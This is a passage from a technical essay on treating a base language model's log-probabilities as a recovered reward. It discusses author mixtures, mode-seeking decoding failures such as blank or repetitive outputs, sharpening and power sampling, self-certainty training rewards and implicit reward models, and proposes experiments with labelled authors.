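For base models, the evidence fits author weights and some knowledge of characters better than one agent's values. The coin-flip result suggests that the models have no stake in the outcome, and in the interviews, opinions changed with the speaker. Either explanation could account for the difference between Llama and Gemma, because Christian and colleagues kept the apparent speaker fixed in their prompts and did not control the two models' training data.

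Researchers could train a base model on a corpus whose authors they know, and measure how often each group of authors answers a given question with "freedom" or "love". They could then ask the model the same question after various openings that reveal something about the speaker but don't otherwise hint at the answer. For each opening, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each group wrote it. Averaging the groups' answer rates, weighted by these probabilities, gives the probabilities that a pure mixture would assign to the two answers.

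In the example with two groups, if the model mixes authors, the log-odds of "freedom" over "love" should be 0.59 when the prompt gives no clue to the author's group and −1.28 after the sentence that favours the smaller group. For a composite author with steady preferences, the log-odds would stay near 0.59 in both cases. The model might also combine author weights with a preference of its own. If that preference added 0.5 in favour of "freedom", the log-odds would be 1.09 and −0.78. To detect such a preference, researchers should look for a difference from the mixture's prediction that stays about the same across many openings.

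They would next train a second model on a corpus with the sizes of the two groups reversed. Under author weights, the log-odds without a clue would change from 0.59 to −0.59, but a preference that didn't come from the balance of authors would still add 0.5 to the log-odds. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, but much smaller models could learn a corpus this simple.

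Even a constant difference might be a habit, like the bias towards "A". To check, the researchers could ask for the worst thing instead of the greatest and again compare the answers with the mixture's prediction. A habit of writing "freedom" would still raise the word's log-odds, whereas a preference for freedom should lower them. If the difference remained when the corpus changed, reversed when the question was reversed, and also biased reports of coin flips, it would be hard to explain by the make-up of the data.

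## Whether maximising the reward produces text that any author would want

If the recovered return described an author's values, the text with the highest return would be the one that author likes best. The returns of texts that continue the same prompt differ only in log-probability, so this is the most probable text. We can therefore find that text and ask whether any contributor to the corpus would want it.

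A soft agent rarely writes the text with the highest reward, because its objective also includes an entropy bonus for variety. But that bonus is separate from the reward, so the agent would pick the most probable text if it had to commit to one.

### Blank pages and repetition

In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne found the exact most probable output of a translation model for each input sentence. For 51.8% of the sentences, that output was empty, as Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel recount in *MAP's not dead yet* (2023). Also in 2019, Holtzman and others showed that GPT-2 wrote repetitive text when a program searched for probable continuations instead of sampling them.

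Larger models had the same problem. Yoshida and colleagues gave 1,000 instructions to the base model LLaMA-7B, and the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the other instructions asked for a fact with a single right answer. In two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty less often, for 16% and 7.7% of instructions.

Better training would not necessarily help, because even a perfect model's most probable text can be useless. Suppose a scientific paper could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally good and equally likely abstracts, but one time in a trillion the corpus instead contains one of ten equally likely faulty texts, such as a blank page. Each good abstract has a log-probability of −69.3, and each faulty text has −29.9. The blank page therefore has a return 39.4 higher than any good abstract, although it would almost never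 appear in random samples. The problem is much less likely for a short sentence with only 20 good translations. With ten faulty translations, a good one remains the most probable until the faulty ones make up a third of the data.

The writer of the abstracts wants a good abstract rather than a blank page, and doesn't much mind which one. The recovered return splits that preference among 2¹⁰⁰ strings, much as it splits a survey answer among its wordings. Maximising the return recovered from a single author can therefore produce text that the author doesn't want, even when there is no disagreement between authors.

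Maximising can also remove faults. In another of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. The stories average ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the most probable story has none, because the correct spelling is the most likely choice for every word. A fault that always takes the same form can still survive maximising, because the text containing it can be more probable than any particular good text.

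Even without faults, the most probable text may be poor. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that text that is as predictable as possible at every step carries almost no information. If someone writes to tell a friend about a new job, the news is probably the least predictable part of the letter.

One remedy is to search only among texts that avoid a known fault. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of a translation in advance, the most probable output was nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient, though they could test this only up to 12 tokens. Another remedy, which *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) develops further, is to choose the output with the best expected score on a quality measure for the task. If the measure compares a translation with other likely translations, similar good ones raise each other's scores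 instead of splitting the probability. Both remedies depend on a judgement that the recovered reward doesn't contain, such as that a blank translation is useless.

### Li and colleagues' case for maximising

Li and colleagues argue that maximising the recovered reward should improve a model. Their Theorem 2 compares two models by how far they fall short of an expert, as measured by the expert's true reward. The first model imitates the expert through next-token training. The second maximises the reward recovered from the first, with no entropy bonus. If H is again the length of the text and ε the largest gap in log-probability between the first model and the expert at any token, then, ignoring constant factors,

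shortfall of the imitator ≤ H²ε

shortfall of the maximiser ≤ Hε

For 1,000 tokens and an ε of 0.0001, these limits are 100 and 0.1.

The square comes from multiplying two effects. The imitator's log-probability for a whole text can be off by up to Hε, so it may write bad texts too often by roughly that proportion. Each bad text can lower the return by up to H, because the theorem assumes a reward between 0 and 1 for every token. The maximiser is affected only by errors in the returns. As in Theorem 1, these distort the difference in return between two texts by at most 2αHε, so the text it chooses can fall below the expert's average return by at most that amount.

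Both formulas are upper limits, so they don't prove that the maximiser beats the imitator in any particular case. The result also depends heavily on assuming a single soft-optimal expert, whose return for a text is its log-probability plus a constant. If the expert leaves the page blank more often than they write any particular abstract, this assumption implies that they like a blank page best, and the maximiser will produce one. For a corpus by many people, the expert is a composite of its authors, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the text will satisfy any of them.

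Li and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. They kept one copy fixed to supply the recovered reward and trained another to maximise it. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains of 1.4 to 10.7 points on individual benchmarks. In their printed example, the original model failed to solve a problem and drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. They argue that a second round of training would bring no further improvement, because a model that already maximises its reward is also optimal for the reward recovered from it.

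### Sharpening

Sharpening is a compromise between sampling from a model and always taking its most probable text. It raises the probability p of every text to a power k greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to one. Since pᵏ equals exp(k log p), the sharpened model behaves like a soft agent with the same recovered return and a temperature of 1/k. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, express this as a trade-off in which the sharpened distribution maximises the expected log-probability plus 1/k times the entropy. Raising k therefore gives less weight to variety while leaving the composite author's reward unchanged.

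Lowering the sampling temperature at each token has a different effect from sharpening whole texts. Suppose one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. Sharpening whole texts with a k of 2 squares the probability of each text, which gives the first opening a weight of 0.16 and the second 0.12, so the first becomes more likely. Halving the temperature at each token squares the probability of each opening, which gives them 0.16 and 0.36, so the second remains more likely. The model's Q-values include the value of having a variety of continuations, and a lower token temperature doesn't remove it.

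In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use a similar example to explain why they sharpen the distribution over whole texts. Their program repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and uses the model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. With k = 4, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8% without further training. Reinforcement learning with known correct answers reached 78.5%, and a low token temperature alone reached 69.0%.

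The last figure makes Li and colleagues' result look less remarkable. Their trained model scored 67.4% on the same problems, so a lower temperature might have produced much of the gain, although the two studies are hard to compare because their prompts and settings differ. Karan and Du found that accuracy was highest at a k of 4, and note that maximising likelihood directly is "not necessarily optimal for reasoning".

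Sharpening has since become more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a method that reduces the delay more than tenfold. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a sampler that added 12.4 points to an untrained model's score by using 16 candidate answers. A model trained to imitate the sharpened distribution gained 11.6 points with a single answer.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that these gains come from sharpening as defined. They found that the samplers don't converge to the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of compute. They compared one of the samplers with a simple rule that generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. They also trained models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely. The table shows accuracy on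 MATH500 with k = 4.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base model | Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% |
| Low token temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% |
| Approximate sharpening | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Keeping the most probable partial answers | 70.0% | 76.9% |
| Training to match the sharpened distribution | Answers became too short to score | 78.4% |

The base model failed because long texts have low probabilities, since every token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A 300-token solution that loses 0.3 nats per token has a log-probability of −90, so it is less probable than a ten-token guess that loses 2 nats per token and has a log-probability of −20. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the approximate methods avoid this collapse because they miss their target. They attribute the post-trained model's good performance to a strong expectation about length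 that it learned in post-training. Maximising a base model's recovered return too faithfully in 2026 therefore led to much the same problem that Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019.

The optimum of Li and colleagues' training is also a sharpened distribution, because they combine the recovered reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01, so if α is 1, k at the optimum is 1 + 1/0.01, or 101. A model with that k would almost always produce the most probable text. Their trained model still wrote out solutions, so training probably stopped well short of the optimum.

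### When probable answers are right

Zenn and Geiping give an exact condition for sharpening to help. As k increases, the average of any score changes at a rate equal to the covariance, across answers to the same prompt, between that score and log-probability. Accuracy therefore rises only if right answers tend to be more probable than wrong answers to the same question.

They measured the relationship between an answer's probability and its correctness in several families of models on six benchmarks. Across different questions, more probable answers were usually more often correct, especially on MATH500. The one exception was a test of following instructions, where the relationship was negative for base models. But among answers to the same question, probability predicted correctness poorly. This is a problem for the recovered return, which can compare texts only when they share a prompt.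 The stronger relationship across questions may arise mostly because models assign higher probabilities to their answers when a question is easy for them.

### Training on a model's own certainty

Other researchers have rewarded models directly for being certain. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the only reward was "self-certainty", which measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Training with this reward improved accuracy. Rewarding low entropy instead soon made the model produce the same character whatever the prompt.

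*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards on the base model Qwen3-1.7B. Two are closely related to the recovered return. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer, which ranks answers to the same prompt exactly as the return does, made the answers too short. Rewarding the average log-probability per token, which removes the penalty on length, made the model pad its answers with repetition. These faults resemble the empty and repetitive texts of 2019.

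A third reward, for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers, worked better at first. It matched training on known correct answers for a while, but then accuracy fell even as the reward kept rising. With the most stable settings He and colleagues found, the collapse came after about 1,000 training steps. Training on code shows a similar pattern. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that rewards for certainty shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, while ordinary training on checked results kept them at about 5,300.

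He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using average log-probability as the reward, to see what the early gains consist of. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right in only three cases. In the other 22, it only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured. Even so, training on six problems that the model mostly got wrong corrected its answers to two other problems. Greater confidence helps wherever the model already favours the right answer, including on problems outside the training set.

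### Rewards that depend on wording

The recovered reward could rank ordinary texts well even if the text that maximises it is one no author would want. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied how well rewards computed from probabilities rank new responses. They trained two kinds of reward model using the same language models, preference data and loss. The implicit kind computes its reward from the response's probability relative to its probability under a reference model. The explicit kind adds a small component, called a reward head, that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response.

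The implicit models were usually less accurate than explicit ones on new responses of the same kind, and on responses that the researchers had paraphrased or translated. Razin and colleagues attribute this to implicit models relying more on particular tokens. Training an implicit model to reward one response may not raise the reward of another with the same meaning, and may even lower it. An explicit model is more likely to reward both, because its internal representations of them tend to be similar. But the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

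They also rejected the idea that implicit models do worse because they must be able to write a good answer to recognise one. In one experiment, models had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. An implicit model judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly but could not write a single correct route.

Both kinds of model learned from preference data and a base model has not, so the results don't measure how well a base model's recovered reward generalises. They do suggest that a reward read from token probabilities is closely tied to wording, which is a disadvantage when we want to know what an author values.

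### From mathematics to disagreements

Most of the evidence for maximising comes from mathematics, where almost everyone who wrote a wrong solution would have preferred the right one. Correct solutions to a problem end in the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones, so favouring probable answers works like the majority vote in the chess experiments.

Karan and Du did find gains on requests with no correct answer, such as those for film recommendations. With sharpening, Qwen2.5-7B's responses beat GPT-4-turbo's 8.6% of the time, up from 7.1%. But GPT-4-turbo was also the only judge, so we can't tell from this test whether people who disagree about what makes a good answer would all have noticed an improvement.

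When authors disagree, sharpening favours whichever texts are already common. If 60% of authors take one side of a question and 40% the other, and each side always uses the same words, a k of 4 changes the split to 84% and 16%. Varied wording can reverse this result. In the council survey, the 60% majority who wanted the bridge repaired used three phrases equally often, and a k of 4 would reduce their share to 16%. Sharpening doesn't correct a mistake in either case.

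The success in mathematics should therefore carry over only to the qualities that authors on both sides value. A sharpened letter about a planned road may have fewer spelling mistakes and a clearer argument than most letters in the corpus, and every author might agree that it is better written, but about half of them would still oppose its request. If the opening makes the writer's position clear, sharpening could produce a letter the writer supports, but it would be typical for people with that position and not necessarily the writer's favourite.

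### A test with labelled authors

Researchers could test this by setting the authors' goals themselves. Suppose they pay two groups to write notices about a park. One group earns points for each good argument for holding concerts there, and the other for each good argument against. Both lose points for factual errors, such as a wrong date. The researchers then know each group's reward and don't have to infer it from the text.

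The researchers would train two small base models on the notices, one on the text alone and the other on the text with a label in front of each notice identifying the group. They would generate notices from both models by ordinary sampling, by sharpening with increasing values of k, and by searching for the most probable notice. They would then score every notice by both groups' rules.

If 60% of the notices favour concerts and both groups vary their wording equally, sharpening the unlabelled model should reduce factual errors, raise the average score for the group that favours concerts and lower it for the other group. If both scores rose even after the researchers excluded the points for factual errors, that would be evidence for a composite author whose reward serves everyone. In the labelled model, sharpening should raise each group's score under its own label, since the members of a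 group share a goal. If the most probable labelled notice were blank or repetitive, disagreement between the groups could not be the cause, and the problem would be treating log-probability as a reward.

A second version could use computer programs instead of people. Each program would write notices with probability proportional to exp(score), so it would be soft-optimal by design. Theorem 2's premise would then hold for each label, and maximising should raise the score if the model has learned the notices well. If maximising raised the score for the programs but not for the people, the people were not soft-optimal for the reward they were paid to pursue.

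The researchers could also have the smaller group copy one notice word for word while the larger group continues to write freely. The most probable unlabelled notice should then be the one the smaller group copied, although most authors want the opposite.
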